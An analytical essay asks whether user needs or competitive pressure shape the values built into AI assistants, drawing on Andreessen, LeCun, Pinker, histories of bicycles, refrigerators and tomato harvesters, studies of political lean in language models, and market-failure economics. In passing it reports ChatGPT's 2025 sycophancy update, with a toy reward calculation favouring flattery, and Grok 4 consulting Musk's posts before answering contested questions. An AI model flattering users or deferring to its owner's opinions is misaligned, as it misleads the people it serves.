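# Do user needs or competitive pressures determine the values built into AI systems?

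## The argument from builders' needs and how to test it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT constantly face conflicts between goals. For example, a user may ask whether a business plan is good when the honest answer will disappoint them. Another may keep chatting at two in the morning, which raises usage figures but is bad for the user. The priorities a system reliably acts on in such conflicts are the values built into it, whether or not anyone intended them. People who study AI and people who sell it disagree about where those values come from.

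According to a popular argument, the argument from builders' needs, AI should end up serving human beings because the people who build it have human needs themselves and must satisfy human customers to stay in business. The opposing view is that competitive pressure determines the values built into AI, because the threat of losing money, customers, staff or position to a rival who acts differently pushes every builder toward the same design, whatever builders or users would prefer.

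Defenders of the reassuring answer tend to give it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Builders share the needs of those who will live with the technology.
2. Builders decide which values go into it.
3. Competition rewards builders who meet users' needs.
4. What users choose shows what they need.
5. What serves users does not harm others.

Premises 1 and 2 make a complete argument: builders need what everybody needs, and they are in a position to build it into the technology. Premises 2 to 5 make a separate market argument, which works even if every builder is selfish, because selfish builders get rich by serving people. Both arguments depend on premise 2, so a problem with that premise would be the most serious. Premise 5 matters only to the market argument, since premise 1 already covers everyone who lives with the technology.

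### Three defenders

The best-known statement of the market version is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z. He writes that AI is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", but he relies more on those people's self-interest than on their good nature. He argues that vendors will bring AI to all eight billion people at falling prices "precisely because they are greedy", since the largest market for any product is everybody. His evidence is the record of cars, electricity, radio, computers, the Internet, mobile phones and search engines, along with Tesla's 2006 plan to sell an expensive sports car first and use the money to build cheaper ones. a16z's blurb for *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) summarizes his position as a case for letting the free market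 decide AI's future.

He has since gone further, claiming in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus* (2026) that nearly all of AI's economic value will go to the people who use it and very little to the companies that make it. According to a16z's feed on X, he put the users' share at 99.9999%. Nobody can measure economic value that precisely, so the number is best read as emphasis.

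Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, relies more on builders to make AI safe. "We'll design them for safety," he said of future systems in a public interview, Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He thought an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner was to blow up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that aviation is one of the most regulated industries and AI is not. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs testing and government authorisation, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces an older remark in which he similarly said that safety will come by "iterative refinement", as it did for cars and aeroplanes,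 and that some people may get hurt on the way.

In the same interview, LeCun granted that nobody yet knows how to train objectives and guardrails so that a system avoids dangerous acts. He called this "not a solved problem", though he thinks it is feasible. This matters for premise 2 because builders may decide which values they want in a system without being able to instill them reliably. LeCun remains confident that people will be in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told a Google executive that when scientists work with AI systems smarter than themselves, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves as a species.

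The psychologist Steven Pinker is the third defender, and the one who relies least on the market. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he calls AI a technology like any other, "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". His best evidence is that accidental death rates in industry, in the home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. In autumn 2026, he stood by the word "preposterous" for most scenarios of AI doom in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), and in November he took up the dispute again at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

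Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, disputes the comparison with ordinary technology. He argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. If he is right, the history of cars and radios is a poorer guide to AI than Pinker supposes. But this objection does not affect the five premises, because builders could share everyone's needs, compete honestly for users, and still lose control of what they had built.

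### The argument at its best

The most defensible form of the argument is that builders correct their mistakes over time. Users notice a fault and complain or leave, and the builder who fixes it first gains at the others' expense. Builders need not be unusually virtuous, nor every product good, as long as this happens often enough and fast enough.

User needs plainly do shape many products. The engineer who designs a kettle also boils water at home. A buyer knows within a week whether the kettle leaks, and if it does, tells the neighbours and buys another brand next time. The same is true of bread, bicycles, reading glasses and most kitchen utensils, and a serious critic of the argument has to address these cases. In each one, the person who pays for the product also uses it, its quality shows up quickly, and a bad one mostly hurts its owner.

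LeCun and Manyika discuss a case from AI, automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network monitors the road and stops the car if the driver does not. LeCun credits it with a 40% cut in frontal collisions and says it made him proud. He mentions the figure together with the European rule requiring such systems in new cars, but the study he cites, which covers low-speed, rear-end crashes, dates from 2015, years before that requirement. The benefit therefore came from cars that makers had chosen to sell with the system, as premise 3 would predict. The law then extended it to buyers who would not have paid for it.

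More rivals should make the mechanism work better. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reports an argument of this kind from Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. He estimates that open models offer 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and expects them to attract customers who care more about control and price than about having the best system. He adds that having several strong firms makes it harder for a government and a company to work together on censorship.

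Andreessen's ordinary products prove less than he wants, for two reasons. First, his list shows that useful devices become cheap and spread, which is evidence about access rather than safety. Cars reached ordinary families decades before seat belts became standard. Second, Pinker credits safer technology to governments and engineers who worked from accident statistics, in a society that had come to value life more highly. Competition may have helped, but it cannot explain all of the 95%.

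The other difficulty is that Andreessen expects AI companies to compete to serve everyone only "assuming they have to function in a free market". O'Reilly's *AI Has an Uber Problem* argues that in such a market, the ride-hailing firms that survived would have been those that the most customers and drivers chose. Instead, it argues, investors' capital did much to determine which firms survived, and passengers ended up with two companies and prices no better than the old taxis charged, often worse. Premise 3 therefore applies only to free markets, and whether the AI market is one is an empirical question.

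### Whose needs, and whose wants

A need here is what would leave a person better off, as they would judge on reflection. A want is what they choose or approve at the moment. People confuse the two because they often coincide, as Andreessen does in a16z's essay when he quotes the economist Milton Friedman on the endlessness of "human wants and needs". People also confuse the user, who operates a system, with the customer, who pays for it, and the affected person, who bears its effects without operating or paying for it.

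A petrol leaf blower shows how all of these can differ. A gardener uses it, a landscaping firm buys it, and the people next door hear it. The gardener wants power so that he can finish work sooner, but he also needs to be able to hear when he is sixty. The firm wants a low price. A manufacturer who competes hard for the firm's order will build a cheap, powerful, very loud machine that gives both the firm and the gardener what they want. Premise 4 fails because the noise harms the gardener's hearing, and premise 5 fails because it disturbs the neighbours.

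The kettle example doesn't show these differences because one person filled every role. AI is sold both to the people who use it and to firms that choose it for their employees. Reboot, an online magazine about technology, observes that the assistants of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic are products that must sell and hold their market share, and describes them as tools with "users (customers)", as if the two were the same people. They are the same when someone pays for a personal subscription. But Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* defines adoption as a decision by an individual, a team or a firm to use a technology, and when a firm decides, its employees get whatever it bought. If the firm uses the assistant to sort job applications, the applicants have no say.

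This also limits what we could conclude from Andreessen's claim about economic value, even if it were exactly right. Economists measure a buyer's gain by what the buyer would have been willing to pay, so the measure captures customers' wants and leaves out the neighbours.

### Where an assistant gets its values

Premise 2 is that builders decide. But "builders" covers many people, and values get into an assistant at several points, with different people in charge at each.

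Values first enter an AI system through its training text. The developer's engineers gather a huge amount of writing, filter it, and train a base model to predict it. The model picks up some trace of whatever that writing takes for granted about manners, politics or the good life. The engineers choose the text, and the people who wrote it were writing for other readers and had no say in the choice. It is fair to ask how much the engineers have in common with everyone else. In the Digital Watch interview, LeCun says that thirteen people built the first version of Llama, Meta's language model, twelve of them in Paris. Although he is an optimist, he has a large reservation about premise 1. He thinks the biggest near-term danger of AI is that assistants from a few companies in California and China might come to supply everybody's "entire digital diet". He wants many assistants with different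 cultural values, for the same reason that a country needs a varied press.

The next step is a written specification, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Company staff write it and can revise it, and they decide how much influence outsiders have. The specification affects the model only through training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that works for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, rates the responses, and adjusts the model to make high-rated responses more likely. Ratings are needed because, as LeCun and Manyika note, it is impractical to write an expert answer to every possible question. Some ratings come from hired people, some from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and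 some from other models. Raters choose between particular answers, while the company chooses the raters, their instructions, and the grading models.

The ratings feed into reward signals, the scores that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI combines several, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users, and it states that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shapes how the model behaves in the end. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and user approval:

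reward = *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × approval

An honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. When *w*, the weight on accuracy, is 0.8, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.66. If an employee lowers *w* to 0.4, the flattering reply has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.66, even though no user has changed their mind.

Before release, the company tests the candidate model. At OpenAI, staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model in what they call "vibe checks", and automated evaluations cover areas such as safety, mathematics and coding. The company then runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Users have the most influence at this stage, though they can favour one version without knowing how the versions differ. Managers choose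 the versions and the measures, and decide whether to launch when the measures and the staff testers disagree, as happened with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025.

The system prompt can still change an assistant's priorities after launch. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The developer writes one for its own chatbot, and a business that builds a product on the model usually writes its own, which gives that customer direct influence over the assistant's priorities. Editing the system prompt is also the quickest way to change the assistant's behavior. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to tone down that same update, while going back to the older model took about another day.

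The usage terms come last. They are the contract governing what customers and users may do with the system. The developer's lawyers and policy staff draft them, and a big enough customer can negotiate them. The terms bind people, not the model, but a company that forbids a use will often also train the model to refuse requests for it.

So premise 2 is roughly true if "builders" means companies. It is much less true if the word means individual engineers, whose human needs premise 1 brings to mind. An engineer works on one step, under managers who answer to investors, and someone else sets *w*.

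### What "determine" means

If needs or pressures determine a system's values, the values would change if the needs or pressures did. We can test this in each case by asking whether the design changes when the pressure changes but people's needs stay the same, and whether it changes when needs change but the pressure stays the same.

Pinker uses this kind of comparison to test whether better technology causes political repression. If it did, he reasons, Western societies should have grown less free over the centuries, and the most advanced countries should be the least free today. He finds the reverse on both counts and concludes that norms and institutions account for nearly all the difference in freedom. The method is sound, but the evidence is loose because rich democracies differ from poor dictatorships in many ways besides their technology. It would be better to compare one company before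 and after a rival appears, the same product with and without advertising, or a whole industry before and after a law that binds every competitor.

The second question is harder to apply than it looks because, in the market version of the argument, competition makes builders respond to needs. When needs change and customers notice, some leave, so the competitive pressure changes too. Needs can change without changing the pressure only where customers cannot see the difference, or where the people with the need are not the ones paying. Those cases are the best test, because if a design improves there, something other than fear of a rival must have moved the builders, perhaps conscience, professional pride or the law.

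ChatGPT offers a small example. People began using it for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that this use had not been a primary focus and promised to treat it with greater care. The promise came after the need had grown, but it also came after a public embarrassment, which is a kind of pressure, so the case does not clearly favour either explanation.

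The opposite claim, that competitive pressure settles everything, faces the same questions and is easier to refute. In its strict form, it implies that firms under the same pressure will build in the same values. One company that kept a costly safeguard while its equally pressed rivals dropped theirs would refute that form, though not weaker ones. The answer may also differ between features of the same product. For example, competition might set an assistant's price while staff decide how candid it is. Some features may result from technical accident, habit, or the different meanings that groups of people attach to the same device, rather than from needs or competition. Sociologists of technology call these groups "relevant social groups".

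## How builders, users and excluded groups shape a technology

The sociologists Pinch and Bijker built a method around that term in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). The groups include users and people who merely object to the artefact. The researcher works out what problem each group has with the artefact and traces the solutions that designers tried. Their main example, the bicycle, counts against premise 2, that builders alone decide which values go into a technology, because most of the explanation for the bicycle's design lies outside the workshop.

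### The bicycle

The fashionable bicycle of the early 1880s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned the big front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so riders needed a bigger wheel to go faster at the same pedalling rate. At sixty turns a minute, a 56-inch wheel goes about ten miles an hour and a 40-inch wheel about seven. The riders were "young men of means and nerve" who wanted sport, and makers sold them larger and larger wheels.

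Women and older men saw the high-wheeler above all as dangerous. The rider sat almost directly over the centre of the wheel, and a brick in the road could throw him over the handlebar. Polite society also kept women on tricycles, although a magazine columnist conceded in 1885 that "the mere fact of riding a bicycle is not in itself sinful". Makers who worried about safety lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back, which led to models such as Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility, meaning that groups understand an artefact so differently that they lead designers to change it in different ways. In their account the high-wheeler was two artefacts, a "macho machine" that grew taller and an "unsafe machine" that designers kept lowering.

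The air tyre shows how such disagreements can end. Dunlop and other backers offered it as a cure for vibration, which was bad on small-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think they had a vibration problem. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, one reviewer feared it would slip on muddy roads, and messenger boys laughed at it in the street. When a racing bicycle with air tyres appeared on the track, the crowd laughed too, until the bicycle outran every rival. Before long no serious racer would use anything else, and a tyre first offered as a cure for vibration was valued for its speed.

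This was a case of closure, the point at which rival designs disappear and people take one for granted. Closure requires only that the groups believe their problem is solved. Pinch and Bijker quote an advertisement for the Facile bicycle that promised "almost absolute safety", though engineers of the time knew that its height and forward seat were hazards. With the air tyre, the groups reached closure by redefining the problem. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, compare this to the programmer's excuse that a fault is a feature. According to Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the standard bicycle after nineteen years had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

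This history supports the argument from builders' needs fairly well. Makers paid attention to people unlike their first customers, and the bicycle became safer and more comfortable. But the comfortable tyre won general acceptance partly because it also happened to be faster, and young men wanted to win races. If the harsher tyre had been faster, racers would have favoured it instead. Racing also let everybody see in an afternoon which tyre was faster, but no such demonstration is available for hidden qualities, which buyers cannot judge.

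How much of the outcome was social is open to dispute. Johnson's *Social Construction of Technology* reports Bijker's view that the winning bicycle was the one the groups agreed on, not the objectively best one. Pinch and Bijker add that nobody had to treat speed as what mattered, or a race track as a fair test of it. That is true, but the tyre still had to be faster on the track, or the redefinition would have failed. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* explains that strict constructivists refuse on principle to explain a product's success by its real properties. The bicycle suggests that this goes too far. A chain drive lets a small wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals, so a bicycle no longer needed a high wheel to go fast. Without it, the racers and the cautious riders might never have agreed on a machine.

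### Money and missing groups

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the constructivist method in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). As Brey summarizes him, Winner complained that constructivists study the groups that help build a technology but overlook the people who are affected by it and were excluded from building it. He also said that they neglect the design's consequences and the deeper social forces behind it, and do not judge whether it was good.

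Klein and Kleinman explain how Bijker's method can leave people out. The researcher starts with a few participants, asks them who else matters, interviews those people, and continues until no new names come up, so anyone whom no participant thinks of is missed. Even for the bicycle, the list of important participants is unsettled, since Bijker's 1995 account gives manufacturers, Parliament and advertising prominent roles that they did not have in the 1984 paper. Klein and Kleinman also object that Pinch and Bijker's diagrams place the groups around the artefact as though all had equal power, and that the reader never learns why one group's meaning won. They want researchers to look first at the "rules of play", such as property, patents and law, that give some groups more resources than others before any design work begins.

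The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation of this kind in *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum* (1985). An ordinary refrigerator hums because it uses an electric motor to compress a gas. The absorption refrigerator, designed by Swedish inventors and sold by Electrolux, used a gas flame instead of a motor, so it was silent and had little in it to wear out. It also had a safety advantage, since early refrigerants were toxic and machines with moving parts inevitably leaked, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Dynamic Duo Confronts Refrigerator Menace*. Albert Einstein began designing refrigerators after reading about a family killed by such a leak.

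Servel was the main maker of gas refrigerators in the United States. Its rivals included General Electric, General Motors and Westinghouse, which could spend far more than Servel on research, factories, dealers and advertising. General Electric had another reason to prefer electric refrigerators because it sold equipment to power companies, and an appliance that runs day and night increases demand for electricity. Servel left the business in the 1950s. Cowan concludes that Americans ended up with electric refrigerators because the firms behind them were larger and more aggressive, and that neither technical merit nor householders' preferences decided the outcome.

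Her evidence that the contest was unequal is more convincing than her account of what a fair one would have produced. The gas model might have lost anyway, because an absorption machine needs more energy for the same cooling, and compressors became quieter and their refrigerants less poisonous. General Electric's engineers presumably liked quiet kitchens too, so Premise 1 was true of them, but it made no visible difference because the company's stake in electricity favored the compressor.

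The people in the refrigerator story could choose which machine to buy, but *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes a case in which the people with the most at stake had no part in the purchase. From the late 1940s, University of California researchers developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass by cutting the plants and shaking the fruit loose. It replaced crews of farmworkers who had gone through each field three or four times. Plant breeders helped by developing tougher, less tasty tomatoes.

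The harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved five to seven dollars a ton. At a saving of six dollars a ton, a grower had to harvest more than 8,000 tons to earn back the purchase price, so the machine suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though the smaller number produced considerably more tomatoes. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The US government also contributed to these changes when it closed the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms, at the end of 1964. Growers who had relied on those labourers then had a new reason to mechanize.

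Winner knows of nobody who thinks the harvester was a plot. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that its developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long habit in American agricultural colleges of working on the problems of large farms. The developers worked for a public university, so no rival was threatening to take their customers. Competition affected small growers later, when they had to sell against neighbours with lower costs.

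The researchers ate tomatoes like everybody else but did not pick them for a living, so Premise 1 covers people's needs as consumers much better than their needs as workers. The farmworkers' objections reached the university through a lawsuit that a legal aid organization brought for them after many of the jobs had gone. The university answered that accepting the charges would mean giving up all research with a practical use.

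In another of Winner's cases, the customer made the decision. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines, at an estimated cost of $500,000, in the Chicago foundry that cast parts for his reapers. The new castings were worse and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, once they had served his purpose of replacing the skilled men who had organized a union. Historians tell a related story about numerically controlled machine tools. Weakening the union may have lowered wages and so given McCormick a long-run advantage over rivals, but the theory that competitive pressure settles everything does not predict much if it can explain both good, cheap castings and bad, expensive ones.

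### How outsiders get in

Constructivists had begun to answer Winner well before Klein and Kleinman wrote. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, agreed that groups are unequal and that closure is seldom democratic. But he argued that the case studies show people other than engineers shaping technology, so nothing in principle stops weaker groups from doing the same. He added that closure is never final, and that these groups usually know their own interests well but lack the means to press them. Brey thought most of Winner's complaints were about what constructivists had chosen to study, and that only the one about deeper social forces called their method into question.

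Bijker had meanwhile added the concept of a technological frame to bring social structure into the method. A frame is the set of goals, theories, rules of thumb and model examples that guides how a group thinks about an artefact. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, applied the concept to Connected Kids, an online guide to youth services in Troy, New York, and interviewed 37 people involved in the project. A city official had proposed the guide, but two professors led the project and, with a colleague, won a $900,000 grant from the National Science Foundation. Prell found that access to resources was critical in determining who led the project and what direction it took. The frame concept, which covers everything from values to tools, tended to hide the role of resources. The amended method therefore still had trouble with what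 Klein and Kleinman said was missing.

Winner's 1980 essay contains good evidence for Aibar's side, though. For decades, American buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing had shut many disabled people out of public life. Hardly anyone had intended this, but designers had not thought about people who could not climb stairs. In the 1970s disabled people organized and made the problem public, and designers began to rebuild many things that had looked finished. The builders did not share the need and learned of it only when disabled people spoke up.

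Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, show that many people in the rural United States at first hated cars, which frightened horses and tore up roads. Some dug ditches to stop them. In other work on rural America, Kline treats such resistance as a normal way of negotiating over a new technology. Farmers later became customers, and Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2023), in *The Model T*, find that Ford's cheap car opened a new market among farmers and in poorer areas. By 1917 it made up more than 40% of the cars on American roads.

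Ford had sold farmers a means of transport, but they also used it as an engine. A farmer would jack up the back of the car and run a belt from a rear wheel to power a saw, a water pump or a washing machine. Others took out the back seat to carry produce. Small firms saw what farmers were doing and sold kits to make it easier. The car companies followed with tractors and light trucks built for the same work. As these spread, along with rural electricity, farmers stopped using their cars as stationary engines.

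This is probably the best case in the literature for the power of users, but it depended on particular conditions. The Model T was simple, farmers had tools and mechanical skill, and nobody could stop an owner from altering his own car. Farmers also bought enough cars for manufacturers to care what they did with them. Even so, members of a farm family did not all have the same influence. As Klein and Kleinman summarize the study, custom made the man the technical expert, so men adapted the cars while women only operated them.

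Someone who uses ChatGPT through its website is in a weaker position than the farmer. OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers, so the user can change only what he types and a few settings. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are more like the Model T. A person with enough skill and computing power can retrain one for a purpose its maker never considered, good or bad.

### The imagined user

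Designers start work before a device has users, so they have to guess who will use it. They imagine a person with certain skills, motives and surroundings, then design the device to suit this person and discourage other ways of using it. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich, in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), calls the result a script.

One of her examples is a solar lighting kit that French designers made for use in Africa. They worried that users would damage it, so they fitted non-standard plugs, sealed the battery and supplied the cables in fixed lengths. The cables were the wrong length for many rooms. Local shops did not sell matching parts, and the plugs made it difficult for a local electrician to improvise. The features meant to prevent damage therefore made the kit harder for competent users to install and adapt.

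The British sociologist Steve Woolgar watched a similar process from inside a computer manufacturer and described it in *Configuring the User* (1991). He used "configuring" to mean defining who the user is supposed to be and setting limits on what that person is likely to do. Staff in different departments told each other stories about what users were like. When someone struggled with the machine in a usability trial, the staff had to decide whether the fault lay in the machine or in the person. A company learns something about its users from such trials, but it decides what counts as a mistake.

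Designers find it easiest to imagine users like themselves. Akrich later called this the "I-methodology". The designer sets aside his professional role, asks what he would want as an ordinary person, and treats the answer as evidence about everyone. Nelly Oudshoorn, Els Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra documented the practice in *Configuring the User as Everybody* (2004). One of their cases was Amsterdam's Digital City, an early online community that opened in 1994 and was meant for all the city's residents. Its designers, mostly young men who were good with computers, relied on their own tastes and produced something that suited people like themselves.

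This is a problem for premise 1, because defenders of the argument treat the builder's own humanity as a reason for confidence. In Amsterdam, the designers overlooked other people's needs because they trusted their own experience. They did so even though they wanted to serve everybody and nobody was pressing them to do otherwise. Builders who know they differ from their users have a reason to ask them what they need.

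### What makers leave in language models

If designers build for people like themselves, their outlook should show up in language models. The best-known test of this is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues. Using prompts that didn't mention politics, they asked seventeen models from several parts of the world to describe more than 4,000 political figures from recent history. Each model then rated, on a five-point scale, how favourably its own description portrayed the person. The researchers grouped the figures by the causes they stood for to see which causes each model tended to favour.

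The models rated figures critical of the Chinese government less favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. But the models also differed when all of them answered in English. Western models gave higher ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and liberal democracy, and models from elsewhere gave higher ratings to supporters of a strong state role in the economy. American models also differed from one another, and Google's Gemini favoured figures linked to progressive causes more than most did. A later version of the study covered all six official languages of the United Nations and again found differences by region and by language.

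The title claims more than this design can establish. Buyl and colleagues compared finished products, so they could not tell whether a difference came from the training text, the hired raters, the company's written specification or somebody's deliberate choice. When one model answers differently in different languages, its maker is the same, so the difference probably reflects what people write in each language. Chinese companies also work under rules that require their models to uphold "core socialist values", so the state is as plausible a source of the differences as the engineers are. A model's warm description of a politician also does not show how the model acts when goals conflict.

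American AI companies sell to much the same customers under much the same laws, yet their models lean different ways, at least on this measure. These differences are better evidence that competitive pressure doesn't fix every value. The models date from 2024, however, and later ones may lean differently.

Comparing models before and after their makers train them on human ratings can show where such a leaning enters. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models without training on human ratings gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models with it came closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. The researchers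 noted that this roughly matched what OpenAI had reported about its raters, many of whom were young and had college degrees. The match suggests that the raters' own views may have caused the shift, but their instructions or the choice of questions might also explain it.

So the people who shape a model may be contractors who never meet an engineer. The influence can also be unplanned. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a question on a contested subject. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it searched for what the company or Musk might think. Once outsiders had pointed out the behaviour, xAI quickly changed the system prompt to stop it, but the company had released the model without noticing the problem.

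### What is left of premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 holds for needs that everyone shares, such as a safe kettle. It fails for needs that depend on a person's work, body, sex, income or country, as it did for the tomato pickers and the wheelchair users. These differences matter more for a general-purpose assistant than for a kettle because people use the assistant for far more things and because, as LeCun fears, a few companies may supply everyone.

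Premise 2 holds if "decide" means "have the most influence". Companies with money and control of the design shaped the refrigerator far more than householders did, and an AI company has even more control while it keeps the model on its own servers. But users and excluded groups also have influence. Farmers altered the car, disabled people got the design of buildings reconsidered, and racing cyclists used the air tyre for a purpose its backers had not prioritised. Builders also pass on values they never chose, through their raters, training text and assumptions about users.

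Even if both premises are true, the first version of the argument fails unless the people who share the need are also the people who decide. At General Electric, the engineers who would have enjoyed a quiet kitchen did not set the company's strategy, and in California the people who decided did not need a picker's wages. The market version requires only that someone who has the need can penalize the builder for ignoring it, as the farmers could with Ford.

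## When competition rewards serving users and when it does not

Farmers had power over car makers because they could tell whether a vehicle suited them and could buy a different one next time. More generally, economists say that competition disciplines sellers only when buyers can judge quality and switch easily.

For some qualities, chatbots meet both conditions well. A person can put the same question to two assistants within a minute and keep the one that answers better. Caoui (2025) analysed such comparisons, in which people judged pairs of answers from different models. The models they preferred also tended to do better on standard tests, and people disagreed mostly about style, such as length, tone and formatting. Caoui estimates that consumer surplus, the gap between what users would pay and what they do pay, grew by 38 to 54% per user between 2024 and 2025. For the average user, more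 intelligent models account for 61% of the gain.

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, measures users' gains more directly, using a survey that asked American adults how much money they would want in exchange for giving up chatbots for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. These figures support premise 3 and Andreessen's claim that much of the gain goes to users. They also depend on what users can notice, and on everyone else continuing to use chatbots.

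### Qualities that users cannot judge

Suppose an AI company could add extra checks before its assistant acts on a user's behalf online. The checks cost $2 per user and spare each user $10 of expected harm, for example by removing a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000. If every user understood this, the company could charge up to $10 more for the safer assistant, so it would spend the $2.

Now suppose that only a share *d* of users can tell whether an assistant has the checks. The rest will not pay extra for them or leave a rival to get them. Averaged over all its users, the company gains at most 10*d* dollars per user, and less if rivals copy the checks. It therefore acts only if

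10*d* > 2, or *d* > 0.2.

If one user in four can tell, the company gains up to $2.50 and may add the checks. If one in ten can tell, it gains at most $1 and leaves them out, even though they would save users five times what they cost. A well-informed quarter of users can therefore get protection for the other three quarters, but when hardly anyone can tell, competition gives the company no reason to add the checks.

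*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to show how badly a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. In a dollar version of the model, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so there is only one price. At $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and nobody buys. At $600, owners of the better cars no longer sell, and the average car on offer is worth only $450 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less than the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

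Real markets rarely collapse like this, partly because sellers and governments have found remedies. Akerlof lists guarantees, licences for doctors and barbers, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. He also observes that restaurant chains in the United States tend to appear along highways between cities, because travellers who don't know the local restaurants can trust a chain, while people who live nearby usually know somewhere they like better. AI companies have famous brands too, but a brand protects buyers only if they eventually discover what they bought, and whether they do depends on the quality in question.

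Users can easily judge an assistant's speed, and they can partly judge its code by running it, though code that works can still have security flaws. Subtle political bias is much harder to notice. Buyl and colleagues needed thousands of descriptions to detect it, and a user who asks about two senators has nothing to compare the answers with.

Long-term dependence is probably the hardest of these for users to judge, because it builds up slowly and they can't see how well they would have done without the assistant. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who had used unrestricted AI scored 17% lower in mathematics once they lost access to it. The experiment also tested a tutoring version that helped students solve problems without giving them the solutions, and it did little or no harm to later learning. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and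 colleagues (2025) offered American parents a bonus for correctly guessing how the unrestricted version had affected scores. On average, the parents guessed that scores had gone up. Parents who believe the ordinary version already improves their children's mathematics have no reason to pay more for the safer one.

The share *d* can also change. In a theoretical model from *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), handing work to AI at first saves people effort without lowering quality. Past some level of adoption, errors multiply while people become less able to evaluate the results. Nobody has measured that level. If the mechanism is real, users would become worse at judging assistants as they came to rely on them more.

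### The customer who is about to leave

Users may not get improvements they would gladly pay for, even if they judge quality perfectly. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that prices do not show how much quality is worth to customers who would stay anyway. A firm considering an improvement looks at how much more it could charge before people leave, which depends on the customers closest to leaving.

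Suppose an assistant has 100 subscribers and no competitors. It is worth $25 a month to each of 60 regular users and $20 to each of 40 casual ones. The company charges everyone $20 and takes in $2,000, because charging $25 would drive off the casual users and leave it with $1,500. Its engineers then propose a check that catches invented citations. The check costs $3 per user and is worth $8 to each regular user and $1 to each casual one. In total it is worth $520 and costs $300, so the company ought to build it.

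It won't, as long as everyone gets the same product at the same price. To keep all its subscribers, the company can raise the price by only $1, and its profit falls to $1,800. If it gives up the casual users and charges the regulars $33, it also makes $1,800. The casual users determine the company's choice, although they are the minority and care least. If they cared most about some feature, the company might spend too much on it.

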